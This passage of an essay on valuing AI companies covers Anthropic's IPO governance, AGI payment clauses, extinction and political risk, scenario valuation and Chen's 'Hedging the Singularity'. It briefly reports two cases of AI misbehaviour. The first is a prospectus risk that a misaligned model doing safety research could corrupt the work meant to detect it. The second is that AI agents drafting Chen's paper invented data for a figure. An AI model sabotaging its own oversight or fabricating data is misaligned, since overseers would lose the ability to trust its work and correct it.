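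Six months later the companies removed the dependence on AGI. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced in April, payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison reads this as the end of the clause. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. His remark had no effect on what OpenAI owes, although under the previous terms a formal declaration and the panel's agreement could have stopped the payments.

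### Promising extreme profits to the public

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more general version of the cap in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An AI company would sign a binding promise, well before it was rich, to give away part of any profit that was extremely large compared with the world economy. In their illustrative schedule, the company pays nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. With world output at $154 trillion, the level it would reach after ten years of ordinary growth, the schedule works out as follows:

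| Company's yearly profit | Share of world output | Payment | Part of profit given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | 0.18% | $1.2 billion | 0.4% |
| $1.5 trillion | 1% | $14 billion | 0.9% |
| $7.7 trillion | 5% | $1.2 trillion | 16% |
| $31 trillion | 20% | $10.5 trillion | 34% |

The top row is the operating profit that Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic implies for 2036. An investor who believes that forecast could ignore the clause, but one who buys because AGI might bring profits like those in the bottom row would lose a third of those profits to the clause.

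O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing could still be in shareholders' interest. The promise costs little today because such profits are improbable and distant, and it may win goodwill from employees, the public and governments, and make expropriation less likely. But it may be hard to enforce, because a company with profits of a fifth of world output might be more powerful than the courts.

### What Anthropic's shareholders own

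Anthropic has no cap on returns. Its public shares carry the same economic rights as the shares held by strategic partners such as Amazon and Google. Shareholders' economic rights are stronger than their control over when, or whether, the company pays anything out.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law lets a shareholder with at least $2 million of a listed company's stock sue over that balance, but courts defer to directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision a sensible person could approve. Courts would probably uphold a board's decision to sell AI cheaply to hospitals or spend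 a decade's profit on safety research.

Nor could public shareholders vote such a board out. Three kinds of special share, none with any economic rights, divide most of the power:

- The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. Issuing more stock does not dilute it, and it lapses only if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, holds another single share, which elects a majority of the board.
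- Employees hold shares that vote only on certain limited matters.

The prospectus warns that public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Their votes can matter when no majority of the founders agrees on how to cast the founders' share of the votes, because that share is then divided in the same proportions as the public votes.

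Four of the five seats on Anthropic's trust are filled, and the trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees choose directors but have no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

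The founders' financial interest may shrink while their control does not. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly 9% of the company, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, they will hold a majority of the general vote with about 2% of the shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the pledges are not legally binding. Fulfilling the pledges would change who owns the founders' shares without taking anything from other shareholders.

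Public shareholders do partly fund other gifts. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which might make large donations or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) compares the fund to the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give their executives. Anthropic also matches shares that employees pledge to charity. Canelakes cites an estimate that the match will require about $53 billion of stock at $95 a share, or some 3% of the company.

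The fund can grow with the share price. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the rule from the prospectus. Each time the price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price of $83, the board may add up to 2% more shares. The price must stay above the milestone on at least 90 of 120 trading days. If the price rose tenfold, it would pass five milestones, and the additions could dilute other shareholders by about 9%. A hundredfold rise would pass eleven and could dilute them by about 20%. An investor with a hundredfold gain would keep at least 80% of it, provided the board added no more shares than this rule allows. OpenAI's original cap let an investor keep all returns up to 100 times the investment, but none above that.

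Under these terms, shareholders keep a formal claim on very large profits, but in practice they depend on the goodwill of people they cannot remove. Mowshowitz titles the discussion of Anthropic's dividend policy "There Will Be No Dividends". Paying no dividends is normal for a young technology company, whose shareholders expect to sell their shares or receive dividends later. It matters more here because AGI could arrive before the date when an ordinary company would start paying them. Anthropic has a practical reason to treat shareholders well for now, since it may need to sell more shares to pay for compute.

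### Extinction as an investment risk

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts about 94 pages of risk factors. Among the unusual ones it reports are that autonomous systems could do large-scale harm without human intervention and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Another is that Anthropic's models write much of its code and perform some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt the work meant to detect it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

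Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the risk factors in Anthropic's filing the wildest in the history of share offerings and counts almost 70,000 words of them, compared with under 16,000 in Meta's filing. Mowshowitz objected, by contrast, that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would sacrifice to reduce it. Investors still bought the shares at a price above the planned range.

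Investors' indifference was apparent before the prospectus came out. In September, after Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked an analyst at the rating agency S&P whether investors cared, and the analyst said "No." Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might even help sales, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI.

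Investors can believe that extinction is likely and still have no reason to swap AI shares for other assets. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. An AI share that would be worth $100 in ten years if people survive has an expected payment of $80, and so does a government bond that would pay $100 if people survive. The risk therefore doesn't change how many bonds the share is worth, and selling the share to buy the bond leaves the owner no safer. Insurance doesn't help either, because nobody would be alive to pay out or collect. The risk can still affect how much people save, and through that the interest rate.

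So a lab's share price cannot deter it from endangering everyone. If a reckless training run raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point, but also raised the lab's expected profit by 10% in the futures where people survive, the shares would rise. Shareholders would face the extra danger like everybody else, but selling their shares would not reduce it. Those who object have to use their shareholder votes, which achieves little at Anthropic, or turn to politics.

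Smaller disasters are different because shareholders survive them and other assets keep their value. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, told Peck that the realistic danger was an operational failure like the faulty update that cost the security firm CrowdStrike a good part of its market value. A much larger accident could leave a lab owing more than it is worth. Its shareholders could lose only what they had invested, since they are not liable for the company's debts, and the victims would bear the remaining losses. An analyst should account for such accidents when estimating the chance that the shares still pay, but can leave out extinction when comparing AI companies with other investments.

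### Whether owners would keep what they own

If people survive and AI does nearly all the work, most income might go to owners of capital. Some writers, including L Rudolf L in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), conclude that owning shares before AGI will matter more than anything one can do afterwards. L Rudolf L argues that it is surprisingly hard today to turn money into results. A rich person who wants to start a great research laboratory has to find talented people, judge their ability and persuade them to join. Once the rich can buy AI that is better than those people, and as many copies as they can afford, they can turn money into results directly. Talented people without money would also lose their main way of becoming rich or powerful. The result would be an entrenched upper class and governments with less need to look after ordinary people. L Rudolf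 L presents this as a danger to prevent, not as advice to accumulate shares.

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel extend the argument over generations in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They think the economist Thomas Piketty was probably wrong about inequality in the past. When people saved more, the additional machines made workers scarcer and raised wages, which limited how far owners could pull ahead. That limit disappears once machines can replace workers completely. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20% a year, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests half. After 30 years the first family is about eight times as rich as the second, which cannot catch up by working. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing unless governments tax capital heavily. They want the tax to be international because automated factories can move to wherever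 taxes are low.

That forecast depends on property rights lasting for a very long time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt that they will. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, the state and the companies lose a reason to respond to human wishes. A government financed by taxes on AI companies, for example, can ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on taxing their wages. No AI has to rebel for this to happen, because companies that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that wait for human approval. Owners might at first keep their shares but no longer understand what their companies were doing, and later lose the influence needed to protect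 their property from new laws.

The two sides agree that workers would lose bargaining power but disagree about whether owners would keep theirs. A shareholder contributes no more to an automated economy than an unemployed worker does, and the shareholder's income depends on others continuing to respect a legal record. The side that expects owners to keep their power argues that everyone who trades needs reliable contracts, including the companies and perhaps the AI systems that run the economy, and that confiscating one group's property would make all the others nervous. But a legal system could protect the contracts of active companies and still tax or dilute passive owners.

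Owners have sometimes lost everything while the assets survived. The Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's foreign debt in 1918 and nationalized its large industries, but the factories kept operating. Most technological changes, including the Industrial Revolution, have left property law in place, but none of them made human labor unnecessary, so they are weak evidence that property law would survive AGI.

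Even a small yearly risk of losing a claim has a large effect. If owners have a 3% chance each year of losing their claim, 74% of claims survive ten years but only 10% survive 75 years. In the constant-growth example, with cash of 10, a discount rate of 10% and growth of 3%, that risk lowers the value from 143 to about 99. The dispute therefore matters much more to someone who hopes to secure a family's position for the next century than to an investor who expects to be paid within ten years.

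### Taxes, state ownership and limits on development

Governments can reduce a shareholder's gain long before property rights disappear. Each way of doing so affects a different part of the valuation formula.

Taxes reduce profit margins, and a levy on revenue takes a much larger share of profit than of revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for permission to export them. A lab with Damodaran's forecast margin of 27.5% would lose more than half its operating profit to a 15% levy on all its sales. The political case for such a tax grows stronger as AI profits rise and AI displaces more workers.

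A government could take over an AI company, after which its shares might no longer pay their present owners, or take a stake that leaves each existing share with a smaller fraction of the company. Nolan lists nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some investors fear talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in a lab and dilute everyone else's. In a recent precedent, the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. The US constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes, but this may exclude most of the gain an AGI investor hoped for. Suppose someone buys shares when the company is valued at $1.5 trillion, expecting it to be worth $10 trillion if AGI succeeds, and the government buys the company for $2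 trillion just before it does. The investor gains 33% instead of 567%.

Limits on what a lab may build or sell reduce its revenue. As a condition of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, Delaware's attorney general required its nonprofit to have a safety committee that can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Transformer reports that OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security. A government can also limit who buys from a lab. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let it be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is still challenging that designation, and warns that customers may delay or avoid buying its products whatever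 the courts decide.

A limit on one lab mostly helps its rivals, but if no lab may train a better model, existing models stay competitive for longer. In the earlier table, lowering a product's yearly chance of obsolescence from 20% to 5% raised its value from 37 to 83. An industry-wide pause could therefore make today's products more profitable while removing the growth that justifies paying 22 times revenue for the company. Anthropic would also have to keep paying for compute it had reserved for larger training runs, though it might be able to use that compute to serve customers.

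All three risks are greatest in the futures where AI companies earn the most, because there is little reason to tax, seize or restrain a lab that earns less than its investors hoped. An analyst who estimates the profit from AGI and separately deducts an average allowance for political risk will therefore overvalue the shares. Multiplying average spending by the average chance of being paid gave too high a figure earlier for the same reason.

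## Valuing AI shares by scenario, as options and as insurance

The worst political risks come with the largest profits, so an analyst can account for both better by valuing the company separately in each possible future and then averaging the values, weighted by probability.

### An average that depends on one scenario

Here is an invented example. Each value is what the company would be worth today if investors knew that scenario was coming.

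| Scenario | Chance | Value | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 50% | $0.8 trillion | $0.40 trillion |
| AI becomes a commodity, sold near cost | 30% | $0.2 trillion | $0.06 trillion |
| The company captures a transition to AGI | 15% | $10 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| Collapse | 5% | nothing | nothing |
| Average | | | $1.96 trillion |

Within each scenario, the analyst can choose a growth rate, margin and discount rate that are consistent with one another, which avoids the mistake of multiplying separate averages. The $10 trillion must already reflect the chance that shareholders never receive the money.

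The transition supplies 77% of the average, so the result depends mostly on its probability. If the other three scenarios keep their relative odds, the average changes as follows:

| Chance of capturing a transition | Average value | Part from the transition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.01 trillion | 49% |
| 15% | $1.96 trillion | 77% |
| 25% | $2.91 trillion | 86% |

Each percentage point of this probability is worth about $95 billion, and nobody can estimate it to within a few points. It is the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance that, if it does, this company rather than a rival profits from it. If the first is 50% and the second is 30%, the result is 15%. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive help estimate only the first.

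The value assigned to the transition matters just as much. If that value is $5 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the average falls to $1.21 trillion. Adding a 1% chance that the company will be worth $100 trillion raises the average by nearly $1 trillion, much as the rarest prizes dominate the Petersburg game.

An investor who pays the average value across scenarios, $1.96 trillion, will probably lose money, because the company has an 85% chance of being worth $0.8 trillion or less, a loss of at least 59%. If investors learned next year that the company would not capture a transition, its value would drop to $0.54 trillion. People would call that a burst bubble, although the original price was right given what anyone knew at the time.

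### Paying for the right to invest later

The average assumes the company's plans are fixed in each scenario, but managers can stop a failing project or expand a successful one. A real option is the right to make that choice later, usually in return for spending money now.

Suppose a lab can spend $10 billion on research that has a 20% chance of success. A new data center that costs $100 billion would be worth $300 billion if the research succeeds and $40 billion if it fails. If the lab commits to both upfront, it pays $110 billion for something worth $92 billion on average, so it expects to lose $18 billion. If it can wait for the result, it builds only if the research succeeds. A 20% chance of gaining $200 billion is worth $40 billion, so the lab expects to gain $30 billion after paying for the research (ignoring discounting).

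Greater uncertainty makes the option more valuable, because the lab can decline to go ahead if the outcome is bad. If the data center were worth $460 billion after a success and nothing after a failure, its average value would still be $92 billion, but the plan would be worth $62 billion instead of $30 billion. This applies only if the lab is free to decline, as Anthropic is for most of its xAI compute but not for most of its other compute contracts.

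Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, propose a formula for companies whose value depends on a series of AI milestones:

value = DCF value of the existing business + the sum, over all milestones, of (p × V) ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ − money already committed

Here p is the chance of reaching a milestone, V is the value of reaching it, T is the number of years until then, and r is a discount rate chosen for that milestone. V includes the extra profit the milestone brings and the value of the later choices it opens up, minus the costs of regulation and of carrying out the plan.

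They apply the formula to an anonymous Swiss start-up that makes software for energy trading. Its investors will release most of their money only if two trial customers start paying. In millions of Swiss francs:

| Milestone | Years away | Chance | Value if reached | Discount rate | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable system, two trials being set up | 0.25 | 82% | 13.9 | 15% | 11.0 |
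| Two paying trial customers | 0.5 | 67% | 34.9 | 20% | 21.4 |
| First recurring revenue | 1 | 52% | 79.3 | 25% | 33.0 |
| At least ten customers and its own mature model | 2 | 38% | 198.5 | 30% | 44.6 |

The milestones add up to 110. Subtracting 15 of committed capital and adding 5 for the team and its intellectual property gives 100. Lowering all four probabilities by 10 percentage points gives 77, and raising them by 10 points gives 123. The last milestone accounts for about 52% of that range by the paper's own figures, although the share stated in its text is more than 60%.

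The start-up was asking investors for a valuation of exactly 100 million francs. The match is weak evidence for the method because the inputs came from the start-up's own plan. The formula may also count some value twice, because the value of an early milestone already includes the choices it opens up, and the formula then adds the value of the later milestones. Kurz and colleagues present the case as a demonstration of the method, not as evidence that it predicts prices.

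For AGI, the money already committed is the only input an analyst can look up. Drug companies can estimate p from decades of records showing how many drugs pass each stage of testing, but Kurz and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable records exist for AI milestones. They instead ask experts to compare projects in pairs, then check each expert's answers for contradictions. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and there is no record of past AGI projects to correct them against.

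The other inputs are also hard to estimate. V, the value of reaching the milestone, depends on how fast the economy grows and how much profit competitors leave. Estimates of T, the years until the milestone, can shift by decades depending on how AGI is defined. The discount rate, r, should fall as a start-up passes its milestones and becomes less risky, but passing an AGI milestone could raise interest rates across the economy. A $10 trillion milestone with a 30% chance of success is worth $1.5 trillion today if it is five years away and r is 15%, but only about $0.02 trillion if it is ten years away and r is 30%.

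Investors also need to be able to tell when a company has reached a milestone. OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to leave that judgment to a panel of experts. The method works better for nearer milestones, such as a lab's first drug trial or a product launch in a new industry. Its main benefit is that analysts who disagree about the total value can see whether they disagree about a probability, a payoff or a date.

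### Why uncertainty can raise share prices before they fall

Uncertainty can raise a company's value even if its managers have no choices to make. In the constant-growth example, with cash of 10 next year and a discount rate of 10%, growth of 3% gives a value of 143. If growth is equally likely to be −2% or 8%, it still averages 3%, but the company is worth either 83 or 500, an average of 292. The average value rises because the high growth rate adds far more than the low one takes away.

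The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi applied this reasoning to the technology shares of the late 1990s. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) infers that AI companies' prices should fall relative to their earnings as the importance of AI becomes clearer. Other economists have disputed the evidence. In *Uncertainty and Valuations* (2016), Pástor and Veronesi rejected a test that Cremers and Yan had proposed, but agreed that the profession needed to think harder about measurement.

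A second argument explains why prices might fall even though the technology succeeds. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models an economy in which a few small companies try a new technology while everyone else keeps the old one. Nobody knows how productive the technology is, but investors learn by watching the small companies. The rest of the economy adopts it only if the expected gain justifies the cost and the risk.

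At first, the technology's failure would cost investors little of their wealth, so they don't demand a high return for bearing the risk. As adoption becomes likely, its success or failure starts to affect everyone's income, and diversification no longer protects investors. They then require a higher return, which lowers the price. If investors expect a share to pay $100 in ten years and discount that payment at 8%, the share is worth $46. Suppose good news then raises the expected payment to $120, but the discount rate rises to 11% because the whole economy now depends on the technology. The share falls to $42.

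Investors in the model never expect prices to fall, because they can't know in advance that the technology will be adopted widely. Economists who study revolutions afterwards look only at the technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi find patterns that fit the model in American railroad shares before the Civil War and in internet shares. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq index's volatility tripled and its beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the whole market, doubled.

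Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code and found that the fall in prices depends on the simplifying assumption that the economy can adopt the technology only on one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the likely decision from "never" to "now", so risk jumps. If companies can adopt at any time, risk rises gradually and the good news about profits outweighs it. Share prices then climb throughout the revolution, except under settings that Gutierrez and Ready consider implausible.

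The original paper reported that the flexible version gave similar results, but it showed only the ratio of share prices to the book value of companies' assets. That ratio does rise and fall, but it can fall while share prices rise if the assets grow faster than the prices.

Gutierrez and Ready also point out that the theory requires prices to fall while profits are still improving. In the dot-com crash, profits fell sharply along with prices. Between late 2022 and the end of 2025, AI companies' profits and share prices rose together, although adoption was already well under way. A crash in AI shares is therefore more likely to come from disappointing profits than from the risks of success. This criticism does not undermine the simpler argument about uncertain growth, which implies that valuation multiples should fall as investors learn more.

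### What a dollar is worth in each scenario

The $1.96 trillion average counts a dollar equally in every scenario, although it matters less to someone who has become rich and more to someone who has lost a salary. The simplest adjustment weights each dollar by 1 ÷ consumption, which corresponds to γ = 1 in the interest-rate rule. (The $10 trillion must then not already include a higher discount rate for the same reason.)

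Suppose the investor's consumption changes only in the transition:

| Investor's other consumption in the transition | Weight on each dollar | Transition's contribution | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 0.1 | $0.15 trillion | $0.61 trillion |
| Unchanged | 1 | $1.50 trillion | $1.96 trillion |
| Halved | 2 | $3.00 trillion | $3.46 trillion |

The three investors agree on every probability and payoff, yet one values the company almost six times as highly as another. "Other consumption" is what the investor can afford without these shares. An investor who already owned enough of them to replace the lost income would again give another dollar a weight of 1 and pay nothing extra for more insurance.

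### Chen's *Hedging the Singularity*

Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, develops the bottom row of that table into a full model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). He argues that AI shares are expensive partly because investors use them as a hedge, an asset that pays off when the rest of their finances suffer. The singularity in the title is a sudden AI-driven jump in output. The underlying idea, that shares in innovative companies can protect people against being displaced by innovation, comes from a 2012 paper by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas.

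The model has two groups of people. A typical household trades shares on the stock market, and its preferences determine their prices. "AI owners" hold stakes that the household cannot buy, such as founders' shares and stakes in companies that don't exist yet. Consumption normally grows by 2% a year, but each year there is a small chance of a singularity. In the main example, a singularity has these effects:

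- Total consumption rises by 50%.
- The household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before.
- Public AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, which makes their dividends 3.2 times as large.
- Other companies' dividends become 1.2 times as large.

Some singularities cause extinction instead, after which no share pays anything.

Chen sets γ at 4, so a household that consumes 25% less values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much (0.75 to the power −4). An AI share's dividend also rises to 3.2 times its old level, which makes it about ten times as valuable to the household. A 1% chance of this adds about 10% to the value of next year's dividend, compared with less than 4% for other shares. The same chance recurs every year.

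The resulting prices, as multiples of the yearly dividend, are:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1%, with a fifth of singularities causing extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Extinction lowers the premium on AI shares because it removes some of the outcomes in which they would have paid more than other shares.

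The premium also depends on the household being unable to buy the private stakes. If it could, it would keep its share of a larger economy and be richer after a singularity. An extra dollar would then be worth less to it, and the price ratio at a 1% yearly chance of a singularity would fall from 2.0 to about 1.04. Public AI shares are only a partial substitute for the private stakes. The model fixes the household's loss in advance, so bidding up the price of public AI shares does not protect the household any better.

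In a more extreme version, total consumption rises tenfold but the household's own consumption halves. An extra dollar is then worth 16 times as much to the household, and AI dividends grow about 21-fold. With even a 0.5% yearly chance of this, AI shares have no finite price. Chen interprets this as extreme demand for the hedge, but under the same formula other shares have no finite price either. The result is better evidence that the formula fails here than that AI shares are good insurance.

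In the first of two extensions about politics, the household can give up 1% of its consumption forever to prevent a singularity. With γ at 10, it does so even if a singularity is more than twice as likely to help it as to harm it, because it can't insure against the harm. Chen suggests that some calls to stop AI may reflect this lack of insurance.

In the second extension, the government taxes AI owners after a singularity and gives the money to the household. In the tenfold boom, a 30% tax leaves the household consuming 3.5 times as much as before the singularity, even if 27% of the revenue is wasted. Without the tax, its consumption would halve. If investors expected such payments, they would need less insurance and pay less for AI shares.

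AI wrote most of the paper. Chen wrote 25 tests and a specification of about a page and a half, then had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 revise the paper until it passed most of the tests. He generated five drafts, chose the best one and corrected a few errors by hand. He also wrote the preface and most of an appendix about the process. The agents could derive the equations, write the code and produce figures, but they missed relevant research, and in early drafts they invented the data for the opening figure.

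According to the preface, the formal result about stopping AI is wrong as written, because it holds only if extinction is excluded. Chen blames his own specification, but the agents assigned to find errors missed this one. The main price calculation is more reliable. It is short enough to repeat independently, and the multiples in the table follow from the assumptions, but this doesn't show that the assumptions describe real investors.

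### Would the shares pay when people needed them?

AI shares protect a displaced worker only if the event that eliminates the worker's job also enriches shareholders. Chen assumes that it does. But competition could keep shareholders from gaining, because cheap AI that anyone can copy would replace workers just as effectively as expensive AI from one company. In the invented example, suppose the investor's other consumption halves in the commodity scenario instead of in the transition. The extra weight then applies to a company worth only $0.2 trillion, so the total rises from $1.96 trillion to $2.02 trillion instead of to $3.46 trillion.

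An investor could own several labs and their suppliers to avoid guessing which company will profit. That portfolio would still leave out future companies, private stakes, and gains that go to customers.

Shares and jobs could also fall together. The Citrini Research essay that worried investors in February 2026 describes a future in which companies replace workers with AI, profits rise at first, and consumer spending then collapses. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. RBC Wealth Management's *What History Says About AI and Your Portfolio* notes that Citrini calls this a scenario, not a prediction, and that Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. In that scenario, an investor who bought the whole index as protection against losing their job would lose savings as well as the job.

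Something similar happened on a small scale one day in early 2026, when fear that AI would make office work obsolete led investors to sell about $300 billion of American software, finance and data shares. According to Inc., Microsoft and Meta fell more than 2% that day and Nvidia almost 3%. Shares in major AI companies therefore added to investors' losses that day instead of offsetting them as insurance would, though one day's trading is weak evidence about a transition lasting years.

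AI companies' employees are in the worst position to use the shares as insurance. Fortune (2026) describes young workers whose salaries, careers and stock all depend on optimism about AI. If AI disappoints, they lose on all three at once. Selling some of their stock and buying assets that have little to do with AI would protect them better.

### Insurance or ordinary optimism

Some people do buy AI shares as insurance. In Financial Samurai's *The Main Way To Save Your Children From AI Is To Invest*, a parent plans to build up $250,000 of AI investments in case their son can't find work at 23. The parent calls the investment a psychological hedge and assumes it will return only 2% to 8% a year, although government bonds pay 4% to 5%. The theory predicts that investors will accept a possibly lower return in exchange for protection, but one parent's plan doesn't show that demand for insurance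 affects the price of shares such as Nvidia's.

Choi and Robertson's *What Matters to Individual Investors* (2018) surveyed a representative sample of Americans about how they decide how much to hold in shares. Many said that rare disasters and risks to their other income mattered, but the survey did not ask about AI. Such worries can also make people buy fewer shares. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) observes that AI now affects both people's savings and their careers. It says the two risks may partly cancel out, but expects investors to demand a higher return for holding shares at all.

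Returns provide a more direct test. People pay more for home insurance than they expect to get back, so if AI shares are insurance, they should earn less than other shares on average. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found that shares more exposed to AI earned more. The paper measured exposure by how closely each company's share price moved with weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter from January 2024 to April 2026. The most exposed fifth of companies then outperformed the least exposed fifth by 0.6% a week, or about 31 percentage points a year before compounding.

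This result counts against the insurance theory, but less than it seems to, because shares that insure against AI would still rise while investors came to expect more from AI. In Chen's model, AI shares gain about 70% and other shares about 20% if investors raise their estimate of the yearly chance of a singularity from 0.5% to 1%. Borri and colleagues accept that changing expectations could explain their result. The most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% in the five days around major releases by leading labs, which fits that explanation. They also beat them by 0.34% a week in other weeks.

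Exposure in the study was highest in retail, so the most exposed companies are not simply AI companies. Shares that rise with AI use could be a hedge only for people whose income falls when AI use rises, and the study did not examine investors' incomes.

Optimism alone can produce the same prices as a demand for insurance. In the invented example, investors who wanted no insurance would pay $3.46 trillion if they put the chance of a captured transition at about 31% instead of 15%. In Chen's model, AI shares cost twice as much as others when the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%. If a dollar were worth no more to investors after a singularity than before it, AI shares would cost only about 1.2 times as much, but a yearly chance of about 4% would raise the ratio to 2 again. Nobody knows the true chance well enough to tell 1% from 4%, so high prices alone cannot show that investors are buying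 insurance.

Prices can be high even if the average investor is not optimistic. Wang and Zen Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, list several other reasons for high prices. Investors may assume that recent gains will continue, or buy because they expect to resell at a higher price. Optimists may also set the price if pessimists find it hard or risky to bet against the shares. If half of investors gave a captured transition a 5% chance and half gave it 25%, their average valuation would still be $1.96 trillion, but the price could approach the optimists' $2.91 trillion. Wang and Chen add that any test for mispricing also tests the model used to calculate the right price, so a share may look too expensive only because the model omits something.

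Data on who owns AI shares would be more informative than prices. If demand for insurance matters, people whose jobs AI threatens should hold more AI shares than people with similar wealth and views about AI but safer jobs. A credible promise to support displaced workers should also lower the price of AI shares, even if the tax to pay for it fell on something else.

Until such evidence exists, there is reason to doubt that insurance adds much to current prices. Wealthy people own most shares, and many of them would become richer in a transition that rewarded capital. Those shareholders would value AI shares at closer to $0.61 trillion than to $3.46 trillion. At a price of $1.96 trillion, it could still be reasonable for a worker with few other assets to buy AI shares as protection and for a rich shareholder with the same forecast to sell them.

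## Valuing a few years of profit: the Situational Awareness letter of 2026

Most of the valuations described so far depend on profits many years away. In the reconstruction of Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic, nearly three quarters of the value came from profits after 2036. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, thinks investors should pay almost nothing for profits that distant. In a 167-page letter to the fund's investors, dated November 24, 2026, he predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, will arrive in 2028. He looks for assets that can earn back their price before superintelligence makes them obsolete.

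Aschenbrenner has a stake in this forecast. According to 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), a Chinese account of the letter, Anthropic is the fund's largest private investment, and his wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was up 88.5% for the year through September, Dina reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (2026).

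### Valuing a company without a terminal value

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will shorten the life of a typical company from decades to a few years. A terminal value would then include profits the company never earns. 克克 (2026), in *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic*, goes through the letter claim by claim and describes its strategy as collecting rent while computing power and memory chips are scarce.

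Suppose a company will earn 10 next year and its profit then grows 6% a year. At a discount rate of 10% it is worth 250, or 25 times earnings, and 89% of that value comes from after the third year. A second company will also earn 10 next year but costs only 15 to buy. Even if its profit never grows and has a 50% chance each year of disappearing, it is worth 16.7 by the obsolescence formula, slightly more than it costs.

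Aschenbrenner thinks memory-chip makers are priced at only one to two times next year's earnings. He writes that if the price stays there while the companies buy back their shares, the fund will end up among their last outside shareholders. But the earnings are a forecast, and memory prices have always swung widely. A low multiple often means investors expect profits to fall. Shareholders also collect the profits only if the companies pay them out instead of building more factories.

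The fund is also betting on computing power that customers rent at short notice. Aschenbrenner compares the power of one H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, to a human brain's, and argues that its rent should depend on the value of the work it does. He expects rents of hundreds of dollars an hour. 凤凰网 reported a rent of $3.10 an hour on November 25, and traders on the prediction market Polymarket expected $2.16 in December 2028. At $200 an hour, renting a chip for a year would cost $1.75 million, so the AI running on it would have to do work that neither a well-paid person nor a cheaper chip could do.

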